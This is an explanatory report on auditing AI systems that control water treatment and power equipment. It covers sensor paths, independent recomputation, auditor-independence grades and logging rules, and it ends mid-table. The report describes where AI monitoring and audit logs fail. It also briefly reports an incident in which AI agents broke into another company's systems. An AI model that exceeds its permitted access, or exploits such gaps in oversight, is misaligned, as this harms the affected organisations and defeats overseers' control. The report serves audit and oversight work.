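# Auditing AI-controlled infrastructure decisions using independently recomputed sensor data

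## AI control of power and water systems, and what an auditor can check

Power and water utilities run their pumps, valves, breakers and generators through operational technology (OT), the computers, controllers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Utilities have used statistical models and automatic control for many years. More recently, some have added AI systems that learn from past operating data to forecast demand, propose a chemical dose, or set the dose themselves. The utility or its software vendor usually also reports how well the system performed, such as how much electricity it saved.

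An auditor checking such a report has to examine the data behind it. One method is recomputation, in which the auditor derives a reported figure or decision again from the underlying sensor readings, using their own code and stated rules. This works very well for catching bad arithmetic. But it is evidence about the water or the grid only if the readings are accurate, and each reading passes through a lot of equipment before it reaches the report.

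### The path of a reading and of a command

At 14:05, a flow meter on the inlet pipe of a hypothetical water treatment plant registers 1,100 cubic metres an hour. Such meters commonly send their readings as an electric current that rises linearly with the flow, from 4 to 20 milliamperes. If the meter's scale runs from 0 to 2,000 cubic metres an hour, the current is 4 + 16 × (1,100 ÷ 2,000) = 12.8 milliamperes. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer near the equipment, measures the current and converts it back into a flow. At remote sites, a remote terminal unit (RTU) does the same job. An auditor who can obtain the value at this point has a raw reading, which is one taken as close to the instrument as possible, before any averaging, compression, correction or gap-filling.

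The PLC passes the reading to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. SCADA gathers telemetry, the readings and status signals that field equipment sends automatically, and displays it on the operators' screens. A copy goes to the historian, the database in which the plant stores its time-stamped readings, often in compressed form. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other US agencies and counterparts from six other countries, assigns these systems to levels. Sensors and pumps are at level 0, PLCs and RTUs at level 1, SCADA at level 2, historians at level 3, and the business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported from the lower levels.

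An AI system may take its 14:05 flow reading from the PLC, from SCADA or from the historian. These values may differ because software can alter a reading at each step. At the end of the month, another program queries the historian, adds up the flows, divides the pumps' electricity use by the total, and prints a line such as "0.27 kWh per cubic metre". Most readers of the report see only calculated figures like this one.

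A command travels the other way, from the AI system to the equipment. Suppose the AI system calculates that the incoming water needs 20 grams per cubic metre of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. It writes this into SCADA as a setpoint, the target value that a controller has to hold. The PLC multiplies the setpoint by the flow of 1,100 cubic metres an hour and runs the dosing pump at 22 kilograms an hour. Data and commands follow a similar route in a power network. A voltage sensor at a solar farm feeds a local controller, and the control room stores the values. The returning command might cap the output of an inverter, the device that turns direct current from panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid.

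The value the AI system produced, the setpoint SCADA accepted and the speed at which the pump ran can differ, because an operator may have changed the setpoint or the pump may have reached its limit. An auditor who has only the AI system's log can see the value the system produced but not what the pump did.

### How much authority the AI system has

"AI-controlled" can describe very different arrangements. Some systems only predict events, such as a peak in demand or a failing bearing, and people decide what to do. Others recommend a specific action. A guest column in Water Online (2026) outlines a leak-finding agent that compares night-time flows with acoustic sensor data, drafts a work order with the likely location and the parts required, and sends it to a manager for approval. Some more autonomous systems change setpoints and leave the controllers to carry them out. Others start, stop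 or adjust equipment without anyone's approval.

An AI system may change a setpoint without approval, so the auditor also needs to know when a person could have stopped the command. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes control arrangements by when people can intervene. A system with a human in the loop acts only after somebody approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts on its own and a supervisor may interrupt or override it. The paper also describes full automation, which suits tasks such as balancing electrical load within milliseconds, where people are too slow, and a "human-in-command" arrangement, in which people set the goals and limits beforehand. One plant can use several of these arrangements at once for different functions.

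CISA divides AI systems more coarsely into passive ones, which make recommendations, and active ones, which influence control directly. It advises utilities to limit active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

### What utilities were running in 2025 and 2026

AI that forecasts equipment faults is the easiest kind to recognise. Águas do Rio, a water and sewerage company in Rio de Janeiro, added AI to the monitoring of its main pumping systems in March 2026. The system covers 1,836 signals from 15 pump groups at four sites, according to Exame's *Com IA preditiva, Águas do Rio antecipa falhas e acelera consertos* (2026). The software sends alerts, graded by severity, and maintenance crews act on them. The company says an early warning of a worn electrical connection at one station allowed a planned two-hour repair, when an emergency repair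 could have taken eight hours. The instruments measure only motor current and voltage, and the software infers bearing wear or cavitation from patterns in those readings. A log entry of "worn bearing" is therefore a model's conclusion rather than a measurement. The alarm limits also shift with each pump's history, so an auditor would need the limits in force on the day.

K-water, the South Korean state water company, has gone much further and lets an AI system operate treatment equipment. Its *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a four-step loop: sensors measure water quantity and quality, SCADA collects the data, the AI system computes the best control values, and it then applies them, for example by switching pumps on or off. Slides from inside the company, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), give the engineering detail. The models cover eight treatment processes, run every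 one to five minutes, and set valve openings, doses and equipment schedules. For coagulant, the software sorts the raw water into one of ten classes by temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity. It then predicts a dose with a regression model, applies it, and corrects it as new water-quality readings arrive. Previously, an operator ran a laboratory test and consulted a reference table, which took over half an hour when the water changed suddenly.

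It is hard to establish how far people still approve the AI's decisions. Shin calls the control autonomous. A1-HRD (2025), a staff-training network of Asian waterworks, reported after visiting K-water's plant at Hwaseong that human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses is minimal; the plant has 25 employees, working in teams of four. AWWA (2025), the American waterworks association, also visited and reported that AI runs the major processes there.

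The Korean press describes a more modest role for the AI. Asia Today's *[통합물관리, 미래를 연다②] 사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, from May 2026, puts the plants at Level 1 on K-water's own three-level scale of autonomy, with Level 2 due by 2030. Asia Today's *정수장 점검 61% 로봇이 맡는다…휴머노이드 전환까지 추진*, from the same month, describes the AI functions as assisting people, with the aim of full autonomy within four years. MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026) describes the AI's output as "recommendations" and says operators at the 44 plants find the reasoning behind them hard to follow, which limits how much they trust and use them. MakinaRocks has an interest in the problem because it is selling K-water a tool to explain those recommendations, but K-water is unlikely to have wanted the problem admitted.

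These accounts probably describe different processes and plants. At Hwaseong, the software most likely sets doses on its own in ordinary conditions while operators watch and can override it, whereas staff elsewhere still treat part of its output as advice. The volume of results also suggests that operators do not approve each command individually. A model that runs every one to five minutes produces between 288 and 1,440 results a day, and if all eight processes kept that pace, the total would be at least 2,304. A shift of four people cannot seriously review that many. An auditor should therefore use the logs, not the system's label, to determine how much authority the software has over each command.

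Other Korean operators have explicitly moved from AI that advises to AI that acts. SK ecoplant, which runs wastewater plants and incinerators, announced in August 2024 that its AI would choose and apply settings without operator intervention instead of only suggesting them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. The city of Daejeon scheduled full operation of automatic AI-based coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant for May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Desalination looks less advanced. Najat Amin, a doctoral researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, says in Arab News' *How AI is reshaping the desalination industry in Saudi Arabia* that most projects are somewhere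 between laboratory models and single-site pilots.

CISA mentions vendors that build models for forecasting grid frequency into their devices. Agents based on language models are still mostly at the research stage. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents have barely reached engineering work that requires verified computation. Its test agent for contingencies, meaning the loss of a line or a generator, repaired only 17 of 39 cases, even though a trusted grid simulator did the calculations. The paper also gives a practical reason for recomputation. An operator cannot judge a language model's numbers without rerunning the underlying tool, because the model writes wrong numbers in the same format and with the same confidence as right ones.

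### A figure, a decision and the record behind them

An auditor can check three things in such a system: a reported figure, a decision, and the record on which both rest.

A reported figure, such as energy saved, measures performance over some period. Before recomputing one, an auditor has to establish which figure to check and what it includes, as K-water's savings show. Shin gives the annual saving as $6.79 million on one slide, $6.65 million on another and $6.76 million on a third, while the four components add up to $6.78 million. These differences are small, and rounding or a different scope may explain them. The composition of the total matters more. Chemicals ($1.94 million) and electricity ($1.44 million) make up half of it, and an auditor could try to recompute these from meters, tank levels and prices. Reduced inspection costs account for another $3.15 million, which an auditor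 would have to check against staffing and maintenance records. The remaining $0.25 million comes from preventing accidents, which sensors cannot record because the accidents did not happen.

The percentages vary too. K-water claims that chemical costs fell by more than 4 per cent and electricity costs by more than 5 per cent. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a page published by the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports that chemical use fell by 14 per cent and power consumption by 10 per cent at that one plant. Both sets of figures may be right, because the first measures cost and the second measures quantity. An auditor cannot confirm either set without knowing which plants and period it covers and what baseline it uses, where the baseline is an estimate of what would have happened without the AI system.

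A decision is a single output at a single moment, such as the 20 grams per cubic metre at 14:05. The auditor can test it against the stated rules and limits, or replay it by running the same version of the AI system on the logged inputs and checking whether it gives the logged output. The version matters because some systems keep learning while in use. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that learns from a year or two of plant history and then keeps adapting as new sensor data come in, so today's copy may not reproduce a decision from last March.

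The record contains the stored readings, commands, approvals and software versions. The auditor checks where each entry came from, whether anything is missing, and who could have changed it. Existing guidance, such as CISA's, calls for utilities to log AI inputs and outputs with their times, but a log is still unreliable if the readings in it are wrong.

### Four properties of one reading

If deposits inside the meter had made it read 10 per cent high, its reading of 1,100 cubic metres an hour at 14:05 would correspond to a true flow of 1,000.

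The reading can still be authentic, meaning that it came unaltered from the named meter at the stated time. Cryptographic protection can help show this, but it can't show that the number is correct. The reading is inaccurate because it is not close to the true flow. Conversely, if an engineer with a better instrument had typed 1,000 into the historian by hand, the entry would be accurate but would not be an authentic reading from that meter.

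Completeness concerns whether the readings around this one are present. If the meter produced a value every minute and the historian holds only 49 of the 60 values between 14:00 and 15:00, the 14:05 value may be correct, but the hourly total depends on a guess about the other eleven. Which values are missing also matters, because a gap during a storm, when the water was dirtiest, affects the record more than one on a quiet night.

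A reading is representative if it reflects what the claim is about. It may be unrepresentative if the plant has a second inlet pipe with no meter, or if the operator chose one dry day to illustrate a claim about the whole year. In either case, an authentic and accurate value from a complete series can still mislead, and repairing the meter would not help.

### The same false reading, calculated twice

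When the flow meter reads 10 per cent high, the PLC doses for 1,100 cubic metres an hour although the actual flow is only 1,000. To meet its target of 20 grams of coagulant per cubic metre, it pumps 22 kilograms an hour, so the water gets 22 grams per cubic metre, 10 per cent too much. The recorded dose is still 20 grams per cubic metre because it is calculated from the meter reading. An auditor who replays the decision from the logged flow gets the same figures as the record and therefore can't detect the overdose.

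The meter's error also makes the reported energy use per cubic metre wrong. Suppose the pumps used 300 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in that hour. The true figure is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.300 kWh per cubic metre, but the report has 300 ÷ 1,100 = 0.273. In general, if the true flow is *q*, the meter's relative error is *e* and the electricity used is *E*, the operator reports *E* ÷ [*q*(1 + *e*)]. An auditor working from the same reading gets the same result whatever the value of *e*, so their agreement does not show whether the meter is accurate, however many auditors repeat the calculation with their own programs.

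An error of this sort can also make a saving appear where there was none, but only if it begins after the baseline period, because a meter that was equally wrong before and after would not change the percentage. If a meter drifted upwards by 5.3 per cent once the AI system went live, unchanged electricity use would look like a 5 per cent improvement per cubic metre, which is about the size of the saving K-water claims on electricity costs. This similarity is not evidence that K-water's meters drifted, but recomputing the saving from those meters could not rule it out.

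An auditor who repeats the calculation from the same meter data can catch a wrong formula, an omitted hour or a command outside the agreed limits. Repeating it cannot reveal an error in the meter's readings, because both calculations depend on the same instrument, channel and record. To find that error, the auditor needs a measurement that does not depend on the meter, such as the rise of the water level in a storage tank of known size.

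## Defining the claims, the auditor's independence and the records needed

An auditor cannot check the claim "the AI cut pumping energy by 12 per cent" without knowing which pumps and months it covers, and whether "energy" means the total or the amount per cubic metre of water. The auditor has to agree these definitions with the utility before asking for data.

### Making a claim testable

Suppose the hypothetical treatment plant used 3,000,000 kWh in 2024 to pump 10,000,000 cubic metres of water. In 2025, with the AI system running, it used 2,640,000 kWh to pump 9,400,000 cubic metres. Total electricity use fell by 12 per cent, partly because the plant pumped less water. Electricity use per cubic metre fell by only 6.4 per cent, from 0.300 to 0.281 kWh. Both percentages are correct and come from the same two meters.

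The auditor and the utility therefore need to write down a formula. For a claim about efficiency it could be

*s* = 1 − (*E*₁ ÷ *V*₁) ÷ (*E*₀ ÷ *V*₀),

where *s* is the saving, *E* the electricity used, *V* the volume pumped, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the years before and after the AI system started. A testable version of the claim might then read:

> In 2025 the four inlet pumps used 12 per cent less electricity per cubic metre of water than in 2024. The calculation uses one-minute readings from the inlet flow meter and the pumps' electricity meter, before any correction or gap-filling. It omits hours when the plant was shut for maintenance and includes hours when operators overrode the AI system.

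The boundary, meaning the equipment that the claim covers, matters because a plant's equipment can change. If the utility replaced one of the four pumps with a more efficient model in March 2025, the new pump would have saved electricity under any control system. The parties have to state whether they are leaving that pump out or adjusting for it.

Exclusions can bias the result even when each one looks reasonable. Operators are most likely to override an AI system in difficult conditions, such as a storm. Excluding the override hours would remove some of the hardest hours from 2025 while leaving similar hours in 2024, so the AI system would look better than it was.

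The specification needs separate tolerances for arithmetic and measurement. An auditor who applies the agreed formula to the same readings should get the same answer apart from rounding, so anything from 11.5 to 12.5 per cent matches a reported 12. The measurement tolerance applies when the auditor compares the plant's figure with one from separate instruments. If the flow meter's error could shift by 1 per cent between the two years and the electricity meter's by 0.5 per cent, the ratio of the two years' figures could be wrong by about 1.1 per cent, or roughly one percentage point of saving. The utility shouldn't be able to use the measurement tolerance to excuse an arithmetic mistake.

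The parties also have to decide how much missing data they can accept. They might count an hour as missing if it has fewer than 50 of its 60 readings, and agree that the auditor will draw no conclusion if more than 5 per cent of hours are missing.

Both sides should settle all of this before the auditor sees the data. With two possible formulas, three plausible periods, two sets of pumps and two ways of treating override hours, the same readings produce 24 versions of the saving. After seeing all 24, either the utility or a hostile auditor could pick a convenient one. Both sides should sign and date the specification and leave a copy with a third party. If they have to change it later, they should keep the old wording and record the reason.

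Even the longer version says only that consumption fell. To claim that the AI system caused the fall, the utility also needs a baseline.

Claims about decisions also need to be specific enough to check. "The AI doses safely" could become "every coagulant setpoint that the AI system wrote in 2025 was between 10 and 40 grams per cubic metre, and none differed from the previous one by more than 5 grams per cubic metre". A system that writes a setpoint every five minutes produces 105,120 a year. A short program can check them all, and a single exception contradicts the claim.

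### The records to ask for

The auditor should ask for the following records, covering the baseline period as well as the period with AI:

- Raw readings with their time stamps and any quality flags from the instrument or controller. The auditor needs the whole series, because a utility that chooses a sample can choose a flattering one.
- Calibration files, which show when somebody last compared each instrument with a known standard and what they found. These should include the scale settings in the PLC. If a technician changed the flow meter's scale from 0–2,000 to 0–2,200 cubic metres an hour in the PLC alone, every later flow reading would rise by 10 per cent with no change in the water.
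- The version of the AI model in force at each moment, including every retraining.
- The inputs as the AI system received them, which may differ from what the historian holds because someone may have corrected the historian since.
- The outputs, including any that SCADA rejected.
- Overrides, with the time, the person, the value they entered and their reason.
- Configuration changes, such as new dose limits, alarm thresholds, control code, clock settings or historian compression settings.

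EEPower's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* recommends that utilities log every retraining and update of an AI system the way they already log a changed setting on a protection relay, the device that disconnects a faulty line. The article also warns that most utilities run more AI than their leaders realise, because vendors embed it in other products. An auditor should therefore first ask for an inventory of the utility's AI systems. Otherwise the utility may answer honestly about one system but overlook another, inside a vendor's analytics package, that fills gaps in the flow data.

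It is harder to settle how much access the auditor needs to the AI model itself, because vendors treat models as trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own model, and measured how audit accuracy changed. When the auditor estimated how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's model mattered more than access. Access to the internals was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to some other input.

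None of these tests involved infrastructure such as pumps or power lines, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that an auditor checking a yearly total should negotiate for complete readings rather than access to the model's internals. An auditor who suspects that the logged outputs differ from what the model produced has more reason to insist on access to the model.

### Grading the auditor's independence

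Utilities often describe an audit as "independent" when an outside firm did it. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this covers only one kind of independence. They wrote their protocol for AI agents, systems that act between human reviews, and it grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. In simplified form:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the AI system share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
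|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators review it | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | Anyone, including the AI system, whose own account is the evidence |
| 1 | A second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider, but not the AI system |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Only a provider that fabricates a record before committing it to the log |
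| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No learned component; the auditor has its own data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produces the records |

The middle scale is there because similar systems tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the AI system and an AI auditor each miss a given fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*. Both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 10 per cent, both miss the fault 1 per cent of the time when their misses are uncorrelated and 10 per cent of the time when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the auditor catches nothing that the AI system missed. Adding more auditors of the same kind does not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine language models from seven families whose judgements were worth only about two independent votes.

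The protocol considers the path by which the data arrive as well as any shared AI model, so an auditor who recomputes a figure with a hand-written program may still score below 3 on this scale. If the program reads the same historian through the same connection as the AI system, any fault in that connection affects both. They may also share a mistake in the specification if the auditor and the plant's engineers both misunderstood which pumps the meter covers.

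The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because a single weakness is enough for someone to obtain an undeserved good audit opinion. An auditor under the utility's control can sign an opinion regardless of the evidence, and altered evidence can mislead an honest auditor. Averaging the grades would hide such a weakness. In the authors' own mathematical model, the average overstated the worst-case protection in 92 per cent of the 64 possible combinations of grades, while the lowest grade overstated it in 27 per cent.

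Suppose the plant hires an outside consultancy, which runs its own program on a historian export that plant staff could have edited. The consultancy scores 2 for control and 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a 1 overall. Hiring a more prestigious consultancy would not change that. Logs that reveal later changes could raise the grade to 2, provided the consultancy's tools and data path also score 2.

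A single grade can mislead too, because a 2 does not mean the same level of protection on every scale. In the authors' model, an internal team with different technology and well-protected evidence has a worst-case detection rate of 51.6 per cent. An audit that scores 2 on every scale has a higher overall grade but a lower rate, 45.8 per cent. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades. It also requires a named person, never an AI system, to sign the opinion.

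For safety-critical systems, Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest provisional minimum grades of 3 for control, 2 for shared components and 3 for evidence. They say that auditors who merit a 3 for control barely exist. Utilities may find one more easily than most users of AI, because many already answer to a regulator that could appoint the auditor. A 3 for evidence looks harder to reach. It also gives less protection in a plant than in an office, because secure hardware in a controller cannot stop somebody from feeding a false signal into the wire from the meter.

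### Declaring what a record covers

A record that can't be forged can still omit most of the relevant data. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because its readings might have been incomplete. For 74 of these, the download was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the company's tool would read. A digital signature on such a file would be valid, but the file might hold only the beginning of the page.

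Historian exports can fail in the same way. A year of one-minute readings from one meter has 525,600 rows. If the export tool stops at 100,000 rows, the file ends on about 10 March, and an auditor who uses it to calculate an annual average will get a winter average instead.

The protocol attaches a separate declaration to every record that the opinion relies on. Each declaration gives whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. For the flow readings, the declaration might be "export complete; all one-minute readings from the inlet flow meter, 1 January 2024 to 31 December 2025; 212 hours of maintenance shutdown omitted". If a record has no declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part of the population that the record demonstrably covers.

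The evidence grade excludes coverage by design. This seems right, because combining them would let a good score for one hide a bad score for the other.

### Where the 5.9 per cent figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit catches 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. The figure comes from a formula, and nobody has measured it in a water plant, a power network or anywhere else.

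In the imagined audit, an AI agent checks invoices, and an internal team audits it by running a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. The authors assume that each agent misses 10 per cent of faults, that 90 per cent of those misses have a shared cause, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent catches. Both agents therefore miss 9 per cent of all faults for the same reason and about another 0.01 per cent by chance. This means the second agent misses about 90.1 per cent of the faults that the first missed and catches the other 9.9 per cent. The team reports 60 per cent of those catches, or about 5.9 per cent of the faults that the first agent missed.

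The result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent as the assumed shared-cause proportion varies between 80 and 95 per cent and the assumed reporting probability between 40 and 80 per cent. The formula leaves out false alarms and anything the human auditors would find by themselves. The authors say these figures should not be quoted as expected detection rates for a real system.

Another of their results, which depends much less on the chosen numbers, is that this audit cannot detect a rewritten log if the operator can rewrite it without leaving a trace, however skilled the team is. An auditor of pumps has a slightly better chance than an auditor of invoices, because a rewritten flow reading may conflict with a tank level or power reading that the operator forgot to change.

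### What gives an auditor access

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 is the closest thing to a common standard for these records, but it is voluntary. It is useful to an auditor mainly because it provides ready-made contract wording. A contract can require the utility to log the AI system's inputs and outputs as the guidance recommends, and can give the auditor a right to copies.

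The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A system that controls chlorine dosing probably qualifies, while one that only schedules pumps to save money may not. The logging requirement is not yet in force. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed the obligations for listed uses such as infrastructure to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into already regulated products to 2 August 2028.

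The logging duty has gaps for an auditor even after those dates. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the Act requires logs but does not require them to be tamper-evident, so a compliant log could score only 1 for evidence. The minimum retention period is six months, which is too short for comparing two years. The Act also gives public authorities the right to request the logs, but a private auditor still needs a contract.

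In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. Its CIP-010 standard requires operators to document the configuration of their more important control systems and to authorise and record changes to it. These records could show an auditor when a new software version went live on a covered system. CIP-010 does not require operators to keep the inputs and outputs for each AI decision, and NERC's standards do not apply to water utilities.

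On 17 September 2026 the New York State Public Service Commission launched what Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, calls an audit of gas, water and electric utilities. Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and what types they use, according to *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026). The Commission gave them 60 days to file the first reports, until around 16 November, and none appears to be public so far. It intends to use the information to decide what regulation is needed.

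This exercise hardly qualifies as an audit. National Grid, one of the utilities, told WXXI News that it would provide "the inventory requested", but an inventory is a utility's own account of itself, which scores 0 on the protocol's evidence scale. It would still be useful, because an auditor who knows that an AI system exists can ask for its logs.

Connecticut may follow, as its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator in October 2026 to investigate whether utilities use AI to help manage electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) adds that the petition seeks details of each system, the degree of human oversight, and any AI in metering infrastructure. The question about meters matters most for recomputation, because AI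 in the metering chain could change the readings themselves. Arizona had already opened an exploratory inquiry into AI in energy and water delivery on 24 March, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026).

For now, most auditors will depend on the terms they can negotiate, and those terms can limit what they find. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Auditors who accept terms like these should publish them with their findings.

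### Four possible findings

The auditor and the utility should also agree beforehand on the findings the audit can reach and the conditions for each. Otherwise they will argue over the wording once the result is known, and the utility will usually want a more favourable finding than the evidence supports. Four findings are enough. The examples below all use the claim of a 12 per cent saving per cubic metre, each with different hypothetical evidence.

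The auditor should write "confirmed" only if the recomputed figure matches the reported one and an independent measurement, one that the AI system and its operator could not have altered, agrees within the tolerance. For a past year, that measurement has to come from records that someone else was already keeping:

> The claim is confirmed. The plant's readings give a saving of 12.0 per cent. The electricity company's meter and the receiving network's flow meter, which the plant cannot alter, give 11.4 per cent, within the agreed tolerance of one percentage point.

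"Contradicted" needs less evidence. If the utility's own readings do not produce the utility's own figure, the report is wrong whether or not the readings are authentic. With the quantities given earlier, the finding would be:

> The claim of a 12 per cent saving per cubic metre is contradicted. The plant's readings give a saving of 6.4 per cent by the agreed formula. Total electricity use fell by 12 per cent, but the plant also pumped 6 per cent less water that year.

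An independent measurement that falls clearly outside the tolerance can also contradict a claim, even if the utility's arithmetic is correct. The auditor should then state that it disputes the readings but not the calculation.

Many audits will probably end in the third finding, because a historian export is often all that the auditor can get. If plant staff could have edited the export and nothing independent supports it, the auditor can vouch for the calculation alone:

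> We confirmed that the plant's stored readings give a saving of 12.0 per cent by the agreed formula, but we could not establish that those readings are authentic or accurate. We express no opinion on whether the plant saved this electricity.

The last clause may look unnecessary, but without it a press office could shorten the finding to "auditors confirm 12 per cent saving".

The auditor should write "no conclusion possible" when the evidence falls below the agreed minimum:

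> We can neither confirm nor contradict the saving, because the data historian has no flow readings for 61 of the 366 days of 2024 and the plant supplied no other record for those days.

A utility that expects a contradiction might withhold records to get this outcome instead. The finding should therefore name the missing record and state whether the utility lost it, never kept it or refused to hand it over.

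## Collecting raw telemetry and tracing how it was processed

An auditor who wants the treatment plant's 14:05 flow reading can look for it in six places. Copies further from the meter are usually easier to get, but more software has processed them and more people could have changed them.

| Collection point | What has already happened to the reading | Who could have changed it | Cost or risk of collecting there |
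|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument output | The meter has applied its own calibration and smoothing | The technician who maintains the meter; anyone who can reach its wiring | A site visit and extra hardware for every signal; a wiring mistake can disturb live control |
| Controller | The PLC has converted the current into a number and applied its scale | Anyone who can change the PLC's program or settings | Queries use the processing time of a device that is running pumps |
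| Network copy | The PLC has packed the number into a message, possibly leaving out small changes | Anyone who controls the PLC or can insert messages on the network | Capture equipment, storage and software to decode the messages |
| Historian | Software has dropped some readings and may have averaged or corrected others | Historian administrators and engineers with editing rights | Cheap, and it covers past years, but the lost detail is gone |
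| Vendor cloud | The vendor may have cleaned the data and filled gaps to suit its model | All of the above, and the vendor's staff | The vendor's consent, and possibly another country's law |
| Exported report | Somebody has selected, averaged and rounded the figures | All of the above, and whoever prepared or opened the file | Almost nothing, but it has the least detail |

The period of the claim often determines which source an auditor can use. Equipment that copies signals or network traffic records nothing from before its installation, and a PLC typically keeps only recent values. An auditor who arrives in 2026 to check a claim about 2024 and 2025 will depend mostly on the historian. Copying the PLC's readings for two weeks is still worthwhile, because comparing them with the historian's shows how the historian processes readings. The plant's configuration records should then show whether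 it processed them the same way in 2024.

That copying has to put little load on the plant's devices. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, note that these devices have limited memory and processing power and may stay in service for 15 to 20 years. A program that queries an old PLC too often could slow its control of the pumps.

Collection gets much harder when the readings belong to many owners. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, an expert panel needed five months and about 150 formal requests to gather its data, according to the news agency Lusa (2025). Some third parties refused consent, and some data had never existed, particularly for household solar panels. According to the panel's final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), missing fault recordings prevented the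 panel from finding out why some generators had disconnected. S&P Global reported that the power cut also disabled measuring equipment. Although this investigation was not about AI, an auditor of an AI system should expect a similar problem, because the event in dispute may have interrupted the record.

A vendor can sometimes fill such a gap. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the European association of grid operators, includes one inverter company's reports of disconnections among solar units under 1 megawatt. The company could monitor equipment that the grid operator could not, but its customers may not be typical.

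### One-way export

An auditor needs data from the plant but should not have a route into it, because an attacker could send commands over a connection meant for queries. CISA encourages utilities to push data out of the operational technology (OT) network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems persistent access to the network. The same arrangement suits an auditor. A computer inside the plant sends each reading to an outside server, and the auditor works only on that server.

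A firewall can enforce the one-way flow out of the plant by blocking connections that start outside, but the cable can still carry data both ways, so a wrong setting could let traffic in. A data diode is a stricter option, with a light transmitter on the plant's side of an optical fibre and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can return whatever the settings are.

The receiver therefore can't request a lost message again, as it would on an ordinary network, so the sender has to number its messages and may send each one more than once. The auditor also has to ask plant staff for any change in what the sender transmits. One-way export protects the plant from the auditor's connection, but it doesn't stop the plant from altering readings before sending them.

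The outside server needs protection too. CISA warns that attackers could use centralised operating data to plan more targeted damage. It considers engineering records, such as network diagrams and control logic, especially valuable to attackers because such records stay useful for a long time.

### Scaling, units and averaging

The auditor can quickly find a scaling error in the two-week comparison by plotting each historian value against the PLC value for the same minute. If nothing has changed the scale, the points lie on a line through zero with a slope of 1. A slope of 1.10 suggests that the two systems use different ranges for the meter. A slope of 0.278 means that one uses litres per second and the other cubic metres per hour. For earlier years, which have no second copy, the auditor can look for sudden steps in the readings and check whether they coincide with a change of settings.

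Averaging smooths a series and hides short extremes. The auditor can test for it by averaging the PLC readings over one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then comparing each version with the historian's values. The historian may also label its values. OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging plant data, has status codes that mark a value as raw, calculated or interpolated (estimated from neighbouring values). The OPC Foundation's *5.3 Aggregates StatusCodes* also lists a "partial" code for values calculated from an incomplete interval.

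The "raw" label can mislead an auditor. According to the OPC Foundation's *6.5.3 ReadRawModifiedDetails structure*, a request for raw values returns the data saved in the historian. If the PLC averaged the flow before sending it, the historian would still return that average as a raw value, even though an auditor would not consider it a raw reading.

### Reporting only on change

To save space, many systems report a reading only when it differs enough from the last one they reported. The range of differences they ignore, called a deadband, can completely hide a breach of a limit.

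Suppose the plant has to keep at least 0.20 milligrams of chlorine per litre of water. Its historian stores a value only if it differs by more than 0.02 from the last stored one. The sensor produces five readings, one a minute:

| Minute | Reading (mg/L) | Difference from last stored value | Stored? | Below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
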